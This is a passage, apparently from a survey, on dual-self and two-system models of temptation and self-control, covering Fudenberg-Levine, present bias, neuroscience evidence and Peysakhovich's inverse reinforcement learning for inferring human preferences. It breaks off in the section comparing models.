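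Suppose a donut gives 4 units of pleasure now and nothing later, while kale gives 1 unit now and a later health benefit worth 5. The long-run self values the kale at 6 and the donut at 4, but choosing the kale means giving up 3 units of immediate pleasure, which carries a self-control penalty of 3Γ. If Γ is 1, the kale nets only 3, so the person eats the donut. If the person orders a week ahead, neither food affects the short-run self on the day of ordering, so the long-run self can choose kale without any penalty. The person's preference reverses between the two dates even though the long-run self's values for the foods stay the same.

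The model also explains why people pay to have fewer options. With Γ at 1, removing the donut raises the value of lunch from 4 to 6. With Γ at 0.5, the person eats the kale either way, but resisting the donut lowers the value of lunch by 1.5, and they would give up as much as that to have it out of sight. So people who never give in may still want a restriction. This may have been true of some of the Chicago customers who asked for the restriction without having reversed their choices. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer had earlier derived a similar loss from temptation from assumptions about how people rank menus.

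Fudenberg and Levine think the control cost should more than double when the temptation doubles. They discuss a choice between broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. Suppose the immediate pleasures are 0, 2 and 4, the total values are 10, 7 and 4, and the control cost is half the square of the pleasure given up. With only broccoli and yogurt on the menu, broccoli is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and yogurt 7, so the person eats broccoli. When ice cream joins the menu, broccoli falls to 10 − 8 = 2 and yogurt to 7 − 2 = 5, while ice cream is worth 4, so the person eats yogurt. Under Boltzmann rationality, adding ice cream couldn't change whether broccoli or yogurt is more likely to be chosen, because the odds between two options depend only on those two options.

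### Bank account and pocket cash

Fudenberg and Levine apply the model to saving. Each period begins at a bank, where the person divides their wealth between savings and pocket cash. The person then goes to a nightclub, where they can spend the cash but cannot reach the savings. The short-run self at the nightclub wants to spend all the cash. At the bank there is nothing to buy, so the short-run self has no stake in the decision, and the long-run self can set the amount of cash without using self-control. It sets the amount it wants the person to spend, and the person spends all of it at the nightclub.

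The same person saves less if all their wealth is within reach. With logarithmic utility, they save a fraction δ/(1 + Γ(1 − δ)) of their wealth each period, where δ is the long-run self's discount factor. If δ is 0.9 and Γ is 1, they save 82 percent without the bank and 90 percent with it. Two people with identical preferences can therefore save different amounts if only one of them can leave money at the bank.

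The self-control problem remains when people receive unexpected money they can spend right away. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a person has $300 in cash and $300,000 in wealth. If they receive up to $15 at the nightclub, they spend all of it, because saving it isn't worth the self-control required. If they receive more, they save part of it. If the same small sum arrived in their bank account, they would save nearly all of it.

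The dual-self model also offers a solution to a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described. Many people refuse a 50-50 bet of losing $100 or winning $105. If someone refused it at every level of lifetime wealth below $350,000, standard theory implies that at $340,000 they would also refuse a 50-50 bet of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. In the dual-self model, people judge the small bet against their pocket cash and the large one against their wealth. Watching someone gamble small sums in a casino would therefore give a learner misleading evidence about how they want their pension invested.

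Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, treat pocket cash as the amount the short-run self feels entitled to spend, which can be a mental limit, such as $100 for the evening, rather than actual cash. This lets the model cover people with credit cards, but observers have to infer a mental limit, whereas they could count cash. Fudenberg and Levine could account for most of the experimental results they considered by assuming that the short-run self looks one day ahead. However, the fit was very sensitive to the exact parameter values for one set of results, on how a busy mind affects risk-taking.

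### Making the short-run self less short-sighted

The original model's predictions depend heavily on the length of a period, which the modeller chooses. Rejecting a temptation in the period when it arises takes the full amount of self-control, but rejecting it one period earlier takes none, whether the period lasts a day or a second. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, call this implausible and change the model to avoid it.

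They also wanted to explain why impatience declines gradually. Myerson and Green (1995) had asked people how much money now would be worth as much to them as $1,000 later. The answers imply an annual interest rate of 132 percent for the first week, 82 percent for the rest of the first month, about 41 percent for the next five months, and 6.6 percent between ten and twenty-five years. The money was hypothetical, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a short-run self that ignores everything after its own period. With such a self, the rate would drop once and then stay constant.

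The revised short-run self gives some weight to the future, but less than the long-run self does. Its discount factor is δμ, where μ is between 0 and 1. Relative to the benefit, the control cost of rejecting a temptation n periods in advance is μ^n times the control cost of rejecting it on the spot. If μ is 0.8 per day, the relative control cost is 80 percent as large when deciding a day ahead and 21 percent as large when deciding a week ahead. It is still 99 percent as large an hour ahead, so a person can no longer avoid it by deciding one very short period early. The original model is the case where μ is 0.

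With this change, it matters whether a temptation goes away after the person rejects it. Someone might refuse a glass of wine that a host offers once, yet open a bottle in their own cupboard, because resisting the bottle takes self-control every day.

If the cost of self-control rises more than proportionally with temptation, two temptations at once are harder to resist than the same two in separate periods. But it should make little difference whether the second temptation arrives at the same time as the first or just after it. To account for this, Fudenberg and Levine add a stock of cognitive resources that self-control depletes and that recovers over time. They based this on psychological research that has since come into serious doubt.

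### Selves that take turns and selves that coexist

Strotz's selves follow one another in time. In the game behind hyperbolic discounting, each period's self is a player that chooses what is best by its own preferences, given what it expects later selves to do. Beth takes her detour because she has solved this game correctly. On Tuesday, only Tuesday's self is present, and if it wants the donut, no other part of the person opposes it. Earlier selves can restrict its choices in advance, but the model doesn't let a person use willpower in the moment.

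The planner and the doer exist at the same time, so a person can want a donut, wish they didn't want it, and make an effort not to eat it. Fudenberg and Levine's model combines simultaneous and successive selves, since the short-run selves replace one another while the long-run self is always present.

The game between successive selves can also have several solutions. A smoker might quit today if she expects to stay off cigarettes tomorrow, and carry on if she expects to relapse, and either expectation could prove correct. Knowing her preferences and discounting would not be enough to predict what she does. Fudenberg and Levine's model has a single solution in the standard economic applications where this problem arises, which they count as an advantage as long as the model explains the facts equally well. Shefrin, who is one of the two inventors of the planner-doer approach, goes further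 and argues that it describes both people's decisions and how they reach them better than the game does.

In many situations, however, the two kinds of model predict the same behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine show that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a bank account would respond to unexpected cash exactly as their dual-self agent does. The reason is that a proportional control cost makes immediate pleasure count 1 + Γ times as much as before. This has the same effect on the choice as multiplying everything later by

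β = 1/(1 + Γ)

A control cost of 1 is therefore equivalent to a present bias of 0.5. In the example above, the dual-self agent eats the kale if Γ is below 2/3. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with the same pleasures and health benefit eats it if β is above 0.6, which is the same condition. The models still differ in that only the dual-self model counts resisting temptation as a loss of utility for the agent who eats the kale.

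### Many discount rates in one person

Present bias can also arise when no individual in the model is biased. For example, it arises if two exponential discounters, with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99 per period, decide together by averaging their weights. After one period, the average weight is (0.6 + 0.99)/2 = 0.795, so the pair discount the first period of delay by about 20 percent. The average is 0.514 after five periods and 0.494 after six, so they discount the sixth period of delay by only about 4 percent. The rate falls because the impatient member gives little weight to either of these later dates, so the patient member's preferences largely determine the average.

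If the pair are offered $100 now or $110 one period later, they value the later payment at $87 and take the $100. If both payments are delayed by five more periods, they value the $100 at $51.40 and the $110 at $54.30, so they prefer to wait for the $110. Either member choosing alone would stick with the same option despite the delay.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, use this idea to explain hyperbolic discounting in people and animals. Their simulated agent contains many small agents that learn the values of actions separately, each with its own discount factor, and then vote on what to do. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward at delay t is the integral of γ^t over γ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. A few dozen small agents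 are enough to come close to this curve.

The same behaviour can therefore come from one person with a hyperbolic discount function, a patient self and an impatient self, or many exponential discounters. The exponential discounters all receive the same rewards, so that model needs several discount rates but only one reward function. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* extends the method to deep reinforcement learning. Engineers can use it to make a system discount hyperbolically, though few people would say that such a system has many selves.

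### System 1 and system 2

Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic thinking (system 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). The Academy compares the doer to system 1 and the planner to system 2. The match is loose because the planner and the doer differ in what they care about, while the two systems differ in how they work. A chess player, for example, uses both quick intuition and slow analysis to try to win. In Shefrin's version, automatic choices can also serve the planner, because system 1 enforces the planner's rules, such as "don't dip into capital", through habit.

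Psychologists also disagree about how the systems interact. In the competitive version, both systems form a judgement and one determines the choice. In the override version, system 1 answers first, and system 2 briefly checks the answer and either accepts or replaces it. The version affects what a learner can infer when someone takes a donut. If the systems compete and system 1 determines the choice, taking the donut reveals nothing about system 2's preferences. If system 2 checked the choice and accepted it, taking the donut is at least weak evidence that it didn't conflict with those preferences.

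Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, cover both versions with one formula. The probability of choosing option x from a menu is

P(x) = (1 − λ) w(x)/Σ w(y) + λ × [1 if x is system 2's favourite, otherwise 0]

where the sum runs over all options y on the menu. The parameter λ is the probability that system 2 controls the choice. System 1 picks at random in proportion to the weights w, which can reflect how familiar or eye-catching an option is as well as how good it is. System 2 always picks its favourite.

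The Amsterdam snack choices illustrate the formula. Suppose system 2 always prefers fruit and system 1 picks it one time in ten. Of the fifty employees who had lunch shortly before both choices, 74 percent chose fruit in advance and about 30 percent on the day. The formula gives these figures if system 2 controlled 71 percent of the advance choices and 22 percent of the immediate ones, with both systems' preferences unchanged. But λ could also have stayed the same while the sight of a chocolate bar changed system 1's weights, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

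Masatlioglu and Vu's model fitted one set of choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models, including the logit model, which is economists' name for Boltzmann choice. This fit does not establish that people have two systems. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula could also describe someone who remembers which option is best with probability λ and otherwise guesses, or someone who follows a recommendation some of the time.

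Reinforcement learning has a similar division between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it when the action is rewarded. A model-based learner works out what each action would lead to. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) tested 17 people on a task that distinguishes the two kinds of learning. Each of two options, A and B, usually led to its own screen, but 30 percent of the time it led to the other's, and people could win money on either screen. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on B's usual screen and wins. A model-free learner chooses A again, because A came before the win. A model-based learner switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. The participants' choices mixed the two patterns.

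Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) questioned this result in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*. When they explained the task more clearly, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that the choices of a purely model-based learner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. The apparent evidence for two systems may therefore come from one system with a false belief about the task.

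Even if both kinds of learning exist, they are two ways of pursuing the same rewards, not two sets of preferences. They lead to different choices when a stored value is out of date. Someone who no longer likes donuts may still reach for one out of habit. This comes from old information about a single taste, though it looks like a conflict between two selves.

### Separate valuing systems in the brain

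Fudenberg and Levine cited brain scans in support of their model. The main study was *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), in which McClure, Laibson and colleagues scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones, worth $5 to $40. In some pairs the earlier certificate was available the same day, and in others both were delayed. Several areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was immediate. Areas associated with deliberation, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, responded about equally to all the choices. When people could have had a certificate that day but chose to wait, these deliberative areas were relatively more active.

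McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards and another evaluates rewards at any delay. But people value immediate rewards more highly, so a single system that tracks how much they value the options would also be more active when a reward is immediate.

Kable and Glimcher (2007) separated the two explanations in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. The immediate option was always $20, and only the size and delay of the alternative varied, with delays from six hours to 180 days. They estimated how each participant discounted delayed rewards from that participant's choices, then compared this with the participant's brain activity. In largely the same reward areas, activity rose and fell with the value the participant placed on the delayed reward. If activity in these areas reflected only the value of immediate rewards,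 it should not have tracked the value of a reward weeks or months away.

In a second study, *An "As Soon As Possible" Effect in Human Intertemporal Decision Making* (2010), Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these areas did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available. Participants also did not necessarily reverse their preferences when both rewards moved further into the future. The participants seemed to discount from the earliest reward on offer, not from the present. Choices about money therefore may not follow the same pattern as choices about snacks.

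There is better evidence for a separate process of control. *Lateral Prefrontal Cortex and Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice* (Figner, Knoch and colleagues, 2010) reports that people chose immediate rewards more often after magnetic pulses disrupted their left lateral prefrontal cortex. Their choices between two delayed rewards did not change, and neither did their ratings of how attractive the rewards were. If the pulses had weakened a patient self's valuation of the future, the ratings should have changed too.

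In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned 37 dieters as they made choices about food. In those who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, activity in the vmPFC, a valuation area, reflected both taste and health, while in the others it reflected only taste. A region in the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters used self-control, and seemed to influence the vmPFC.

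Together, these results fit a single valuation system under costly control better than they fit two systems with rival values. They are still compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's model, whose selves agree about immediate pleasure. Fudenberg and Levine say the model can describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. The scans give less support to a learner that assumes two unrelated reward functions.

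### Cognitive load and depleted willpower

If resisting temptation takes mental effort, people should give in more often when their minds are busy. As Fudenberg and Levine report, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to remember either a seven-digit or a two-digit number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit. With the real desserts in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering the long number chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering the short one. When they saw photographs instead, the figures were 45 and 42 percent. If the long number had only made choices more random, the share choosing real cake would have moved towards 50 percent, not past it.

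Later results are less clear. *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones. Participants memorised digits while they did arithmetic and made choices about risk, delayed money and snacks. A heavier memory load mainly made them worse at arithmetic, more cautious about risk and more impatient about money. The greater impatience fits a dual-self account. But if load also causes more errors of calculation, a single-reward model with a limited ability to plan could explain some of the same choices.

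The evidence is weaker for the idea that willpower runs down with use. Fudenberg and Levine based their stock of cognitive resources on this idea, citing experiments by Muraven, Tice and Baumeister in which people who had just exercised self-control did worse on a second task. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) repeated such a test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Dang and colleagues (2021) found a statistically significant effect with a different pair of tasks, but it was only 0.10.

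These replications tested the effects of earlier self-control, whereas Shiv and Fedorikhin's participants were remembering the number while they chose. The control cost in the 2006 model can therefore be kept without the depletable stock. But a learner would have little reason to treat a choice as less representative of someone's preferences just because they had resisted something an hour earlier.

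### Disputes about the two systems

In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) reject the division into two systems. Dual-process theories hold that system 1 is unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and that system 2 is the opposite. Four properties that can each go either way allow sixteen combinations, and these theories cover only two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that the properties occur together, and that many mental processes combine them differently. For example, an experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with hardly any effort or attention.

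Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* that most current theorists don't claim the properties always occur together. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already narrowed the definition in 2013. They classify a process as deliberate if it needs working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind, and as intuitive if it doesn't. The two types typically also differ in speed and consciousness, but these differences don't define them.

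This reply preserves the distinction but makes it less useful for inferring preferences, because an observer can time a choice but cannot see whether it used working memory. Wim De Neys (2023) raises a further problem in *Advancing Theorizing About Fast-and-Slow Thinking*, a review of the field. In some experiments, people answer a reasoning problem under time pressure while remembering a pattern, and then answer it again at leisure. Many of those who answer correctly after deliberating had already given the same answer intuitively the first time.

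The economic models don't depend on this dispute, because they assume only that the selves weigh the future differently and that there is a cost of self-control. But it would be risky for a learner to infer which self made a choice from how fast it was made. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Based on a Critique of Reaction-Time Reverse Inference*, showed that people choose faster when they have a strong preference. By changing the amounts of money at stake, they could make either the selfish or the generous choice the faster one. Someone who takes a donut within a second may have given in to an impulse, or they may like donuts much more than kale.

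## Learning rewards from a two-system planner

An observer cannot see which system made a choice, so a learner that assumes two systems has to infer both sets of preferences from behaviour they produced together. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) showed how this could work, using a model in which each system has its own reward function and discount factor. System 2 makes the choice, but departing from what system 1 would do incurs a control cost. Fudenberg and Levine's model has a similar control cost, but its two selves value immediate pleasure in the same way, whereas the reward functions in Peysakhovich's model can differ on whether a donut is good at all.

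### One choice between kale and a donut

Someone on a diet is choosing between a kale smoothie and a donut, with these rewards:

| | Kale | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 | 1 | −1 |

The person picks the option a with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two reward functions, a* is the option system 1 ranks highest, and ψ is the control cost of giving up one unit of system 1's reward. The donut is a*, so it has no control cost and is worth −1. Choosing the kale gives up one unit of system 1's reward, so the kale is worth 1 − ψ. The person therefore eats the kale if ψ is at most 2.

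If the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards. The donut is worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person orders the kale if

ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁

Peysakhovich's later simulations use discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, which put this threshold at 3.3. Someone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats the donut today but orders kale for tomorrow. Each extra day multiplies the threshold by 1.65, so it is about 5.4 for a choice made two days ahead. Someone with a ψ of 5 chooses a donut for today and tomorrow, but kale for the day after.

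The two systems can't be told apart without a delay. When both foods are on the table, r₁(a*) is the same whichever one the person picks, so they maximise r₂ + ψr₁. A person with a single utility function that assigns 1 to kale and ψ − 1 to the donut would make the same choice.

The model also predicts how much people will pay to change a menu. Suppose only a donut will be available tomorrow, and the person can pay to have kale available as well. If ψ is above 2, they won't pay, because they would eat the donut anyway. If ψ is 1.5, they would eat the kale, but resisting the donut would reduce the value of lunch by 1.5, to −0.5. Lunch with only the donut is worth −1, so adding the kale is worth only 0.5, before discounting. Removing the donut as well would raise the value of lunch to 1. Peysakhovich points out that if system 1 takes account of what the person will do tomorrow, even buying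 the kale requires self-control today.

### Planning over many steps

Most earlier dual-self models made the short-sighted self ignore everything after the present period. Peysakhovich lets system 1 look ahead, so the model has to specify what system 1 expects to happen next. In this model, "naive" and "sophisticated" describe system 1, not the whole person. A naive system 1 expects the person to follow its preferences from the next step onwards, while a sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts what the person will do.

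With a naive system 1, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max over a of {r₂(s, a) − ψ[V₁*(s) − Q₁*(s, a)] + γ₂V(s′)}

V₁*(s) is what system 1 would gain if it controlled every step from now on. Q₁*(s, a) is what system 1 would gain if the person took action a now and system 1 controlled every step after that. The difference between them is what system 1 appears to lose through action a. Standard methods can solve this problem in two stages. The first finds the best plan for system 1 alone, and the second subtracts the control costs from system 2's rewards. The result is an ordinary planner with discount factor γ₂ and a reward function that includes the effort of each step.

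With a sophisticated system 1, the person looks for the policy π that maximises

V₂(s, π) − ψ[V₁(s, π₁*) − V₁(s, π)]

V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' discounted totals, and π₁* is the best policy for system 1. The term V₁(s, π₁*) doesn't depend on what the person does, so the best policy maximises V₂ + ψV₁. Peysakhovich calls this a compromise between the systems. It closely resembles the voting among Kurth-Nelson and Redish's small agents, except that there are only two voters and they can have different rewards.

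If the two discount factors were equal, the compromise would be an ordinary planning problem with reward r₂ + ψr₁. When the discount factors differ, the planner cannot carry a single value function from one step to the next. Pitis (2023) proves a general result of this kind in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Under a set of intuitive axioms, objectives with different discount factors cannot always be combined into one reward that depends only on the current state and action.

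Peysakhovich therefore keeps track of two values for every state:

1. Start with any values for V₁ and V₂.
2. For each action in each state, compute Q₁ = r₁ + γ₁V₁(s′) and Q₂ = r₂ + γ₂V₂(s′), averaging over next states if the outcome is uncertain.
3. Pick the action with the highest Q₂ + ψQ₁.
4. Set V₁(s) and V₂(s) to that action's Q₁ and Q₂, and repeat until the values stop changing.

Peysakhovich's claim that every round improves the policy until it is optimal cannot be true from the point of view of every state. Suppose ψ is 5 and lunch is two steps away. From there, the kale is worth 0.98 and the donut −0.98 + 5 × 0.36 = 0.82, so the best plan is to eat the kale. At the table, however, the donut is worth 4 and the kale 1, so the algorithm picks the donut. This improves the choice at lunch but makes the plan worse as judged two steps earlier. If the algorithm settles, each step of its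 plan is best given the steps that will follow, as in Beth's detour around the donut store.

### Keeping away from the donut

Peysakhovich tried both versions on a gridworld containing a donut and a kale smoothie, with the rewards and discount factors given above and a ψ of 5. Reaching either food ends the walk. Starting from the corner of the grid, system 1 alone would go to the donut, and system 2 alone would take the shortest path to the kale. In both versions of the combined model, the person takes a longer path to the kale that avoids the donut. This path stays only one step away from the donut if system 1 is sophisticated, and much further away if system 1 is naive.

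Peysakhovich explains the difference with a simpler problem. A person can stop now, or go on and face the same choice again, and going on twice leads to a donut. If ψ is 0.5, the person would stop at the second choice, at a control cost of 0.5. A sophisticated system 1 predicts this and knows the donut is already out of reach, so stopping at the first choice takes nothing away from it. A naive system 1 still expects the donut, which it values at 0.6 from one step away, so stopping at the first choice has a control cost of 0.3. Going on and stopping later would have a control cost of about 0.5 after discounting, so the person does better to stop immediately.

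The same reasoning applies in the gridworld. If the donut is n steps away, a naive system 1 values its position at 0.6ⁿ. Taking one step away delays the donut by two steps, because the person would have to come back, so the control cost is

5(0.6ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ⁺²) = 3.2 × 0.6ⁿ

This is 1.15 when the donut is two steps away but only 0.15 when it is six steps away. Each step added to the route reduces the value of the kale by at most 0.01, so a wide detour is worth taking. With a sophisticated system 1, every route to the kale has the same control cost, because none gives system 1 any reward. The best route is then the shortest one on which the person won't give in.

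Naivety therefore has the opposite effect here from the one it had on Alice, who failed to foresee her own weakness and ended up in the donut store. In Peysakhovich's model, system 1 fails to foresee the person's restraint, and its resistance makes it worthwhile to stay well away. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments, which could compare the two versions' predictions with the paths people take.

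### Inferring both reward functions

To run the model backwards, the learner assumes that people choose with Boltzmann noise. With a sophisticated system 1, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + ψr₁(s, a) + γ₂V₂(s′) + ψγ₁V₁(s′)

(The formula printed in the paper omits ψ, but the objective from which it is derived includes ψ.) The learner then searches for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable. A two-system learner has to find two rewards for each food, rather than the one that a standard learner needs. It cannot estimate ψ separately from the size of system 1's rewards, because doubling those rewards and halving ψ would leave every choice the same.

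Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks from every starting square for each type of person, with very little noise. The learners received the true discount factors, and the large number of walks made a shortage of data an unlikely cause of any mistakes. Finding the best guess was still difficult. Each guess required solving the whole planning problem again, and methods that improved one guess step by step got stuck on very poor answers. Peysakhovich instead used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make new ones. These are the results over 16 repetitions:

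| Learner's assumption | Data from naive system 1 | Data from sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | Person likes donuts | Person likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong, like the single-reward learner |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Correct order of preferences | Only system 1 likes donuts |

The single-reward learner goes wrong because people who start close to the donut eat it. If each food has only one reward, the donut's must be positive to explain this. Suppose a person takes the donut when the kale is eight steps further away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner must assign the donut a reward at least 92 percent as large as the kale's, even though system 2's reward for the donut is negative and equal in size to its positive reward for the kale.

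In the naive case, one reward function could reproduce the behaviour, since the person is an ordinary planner once the reward for each step includes its control cost. The standard learner does not find this function because it assigns rewards only to the two foods. If it could also assign rewards to individual steps, it would fit the behaviour better, but it would treat the effort of avoiding the donut as part of what the person wants.

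Peysakhovich doesn't explain why the two mismatched learners performed so differently. One possible reason is that the sophisticated type passes close to the donut. Under the naive model, a strong liking for donuts in system 1 would make this path a very poor choice. The learner might reduce system 1's liking for donuts, and then have to explain the donuts people do eat by giving system 2 a liking for them. In this experiment, it was safer to assume a sophisticated system 1, but that result comes from one gridworld and one set of parameters.

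### What a helpful system would do with the answer

Peysakhovich gives the example of a designer who must decide whether the person would prefer a donut or nothing. A single-reward learner would recommend the donut, which gives system 2 a reward of −1 instead of 0. The experiment inferred rewards but did not simulate any attempt to help.

A system that knows both reward functions can still make the person worse off if it ignores the control cost. When ψ is 5 and both foods are available, the person eats the donut and ends up with −1. Persuading them to eat the kale while the donut is still available would satisfy system 2's reward function but leave them with 1 − 5 = −4, whereas taking the donut away would leave them with 1.

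These comparisons assume that system 2's reward, minus the control cost, represents the person's true interests. Peysakhovich states this assumption and counts the resulting standard as an advantage over hyperbolic models, which require someone to decide which day's self matters. But the standard is assumed rather than inferred from the person's choices.

Peysakhovich also suggests that system 1 may be a model-free learner, which learns that donuts taste good but not that they have bad effects much later. System 1's reward function would then represent a mistake about one set of rewards rather than a second set of preferences, as it would for someone who reaches for a donut out of habit.

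### Evidence from people

Peysakhovich's experiment used only choices made by simulated agents, which were built on the same family of models as the two-system learners. It shows that the method can recover two reward functions if people choose in this way, but it provides no evidence that they do. No published study appears to have fitted this two-system model to human behaviour, and Rawat and Rust found "relatively little work" on people with limited rationality of any kind.

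The closest human study divides a person's rewards by task rather than by self. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, analysed 25 students walking through a virtual room. They had to follow a path and, in some trials, also collect blue spheres, avoid red cubes, or both. The model gives each task its own reward r and discount factor γ, and calculates the value of a step by adding up r × γᵈ for every relevant object, where d is the object's distance after the step. Like V₂ + ψV₁, this is a sum of values discounted at different rates. Each term is also calculated as if the person will head straight for the object, much as a naive system 1 expects its own preferences to determine later actions.

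When students did all three tasks at once, the estimated discount factors were 0.94 for the path, 0.77 for the spheres and 0.68 for the cubes. On walks not used for fitting, the model's predicted direction was off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a standard IRL method. Most of the improvement came from splitting up the task, since the same model with every discount factor fixed at 0.99 was off by 32 degrees.

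Zhang and colleagues could also partly check the inferred rewards, because they had told the students what to prioritise. The estimated rewards for spheres and cubes rose when the instructions made them important. Rewards estimated from the path-and-cubes and path-and-spheres trials closely matched those from the trials that combined all three tasks. The study therefore shows that a learner can recover several rewards and discount factors from real human movement. But the students had no reason to regret following the path or avoiding a cube, so the study didn't test whether a learner can separate an impulse from a considered preference.

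The economists Kovacs, Low and Moran estimated the strength of temptation from household finances, using a model of lifetime saving in which temptation lowers utility. Their *Estimating Temptation and Commitment Over the Life Cycle* (2021) finds that the utility lost to temptation is a quarter of the utility gained from consumption. It also finds that ignoring temptation leads to underestimating people's willingness to move spending from one period to another.

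Data on spending and saving alone may fit a model with or without temptation, depending on the model's other parameters. Huang, Liu and Zhu (2013), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, therefore also use the prediction that people who feel more temptation are more likely to hold assets that are hard to spend, such as retirement accounts. These studies estimate how strong temptation is, given an assumed form for people's preferences. Unlike Peysakhovich's learner, they don't infer each system's rewards from behaviour.

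One later method does infer two separate utilities for each item. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines film ratings with choices to estimate how valuable and how tempting each film is. The ratings came from real users, but the researchers simulated the choices.

The control cost is also uncertain. *Can we have a second helping*, a preregistered replication study of self-control in the brain, concludes that its data fit simple value-based choice or effortless self-control better than two systems with effortful control. If so, ψ could still describe how much immediate pleasure influences a choice, but it would no longer measure the effort of resisting. Removing the donut would still help someone who would otherwise eat it, but would save no effort for someone who was going to choose the kale anyway.

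## The same choices read by different models

Two imaginary people show where the models lead to different conclusions. Person A eats the donut today, orders kale for next week, and gives up some utility now to have the donut removed from tomorrow's lunch. Person B eats the kale with a donut on the table, yet also gives up some utility now to have tomorrow's donut removed. Advance orders are binding. A learner has to infer from these choices what each person wants.

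### One preference with noise

Exponential discounting with Boltzmann noise can explain A's donut or A's kale order, but it has to treat the other as an error. Which one depends on how many lunches and how many orders the learner observes. Suppose A eats the donut at nine lunches in ten and orders kale nine times in ten. From 30 lunches and 10 orders, the learner counts 28 donuts and 12 kales. With α = 1, and ignoring the small effect of discounting, it infers that the donut's reward is 0.85 units higher than the kale's. If it observes 10 lunches and 30 orders instead, it infers the same difference in favour of the kale, although A behaves the same way in both cases.

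A simple preference for kale explains B's lunches, but B's payment is harder to explain. If the noise represents mistakes, B might pay to prevent a slip, as the person who takes the kale eight times in ten would. But with α = 1 such a payment never exceeds 0.28 units, because people with stronger preferences slip less often. The learner could explain a larger payment by assuming a smaller α, but it might then have to infer an implausibly strong preference. For example, if B slips at one lunch in a hundred and pays 1.5 units to prevent it, the kale must be 150 units better than the donut. The learner would conclude that B values kale very highly, when B may only want to avoid temptation at lunch.

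### One utility with present bias

Now suppose each person has one utility function and a present bias. The donut gives 4 units of pleasure when eaten and causes 6 units of harm later. The kale is worth 0, and there is no other discounting. A weights everything after the present by 0.5, and B weights it by 0.8.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the donut at the table | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 | 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8 |
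| Value of the donut when ordering ahead | 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 | 0.8 × (4 − 6) = −1.6 |
| Most they would pay for removal, if sophisticated | 1 | 0 |
| Most they would pay for removal, if naive | 0 | 0 |

Both people order kale in advance, but only A eats the donut at the table. If A is sophisticated, A foresees eating tomorrow's donut, which is worth −1 from today's point of view, and pays up to 1 to prevent it. If A is naive, A expects to eat the kale tomorrow and sees no reason to pay. A learner can infer from A's choices, including the payment, that A foresees the problem and gives the future a weight below 2/3, the weight at which the two foods are equally attractive at the table.

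B's payment doesn't fit, because B will eat the kale tomorrow whether or not the donut is there, so removing the donut changes nothing B cares about. The learner could assume that B wrongly expects to give in, in which case B would pay up to 1.6. If it instead assumes that B's present bias varies from day to day, removing the donut is worth 1.6 times the chance of giving in, so a payment of 1.5 would mean that B expects to eat the donut on 94 percent of days. Under either assumption, the learner has to conclude that someone who keeps eating kale has very little confidence in their own restraint.

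### A planner with control costs

In the third model, a planner values the kale at 1 and the donut at −1, so the donut is worse by 2 units overall, as in the present-bias example. Eating the kale while the donut is available has a control cost of 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

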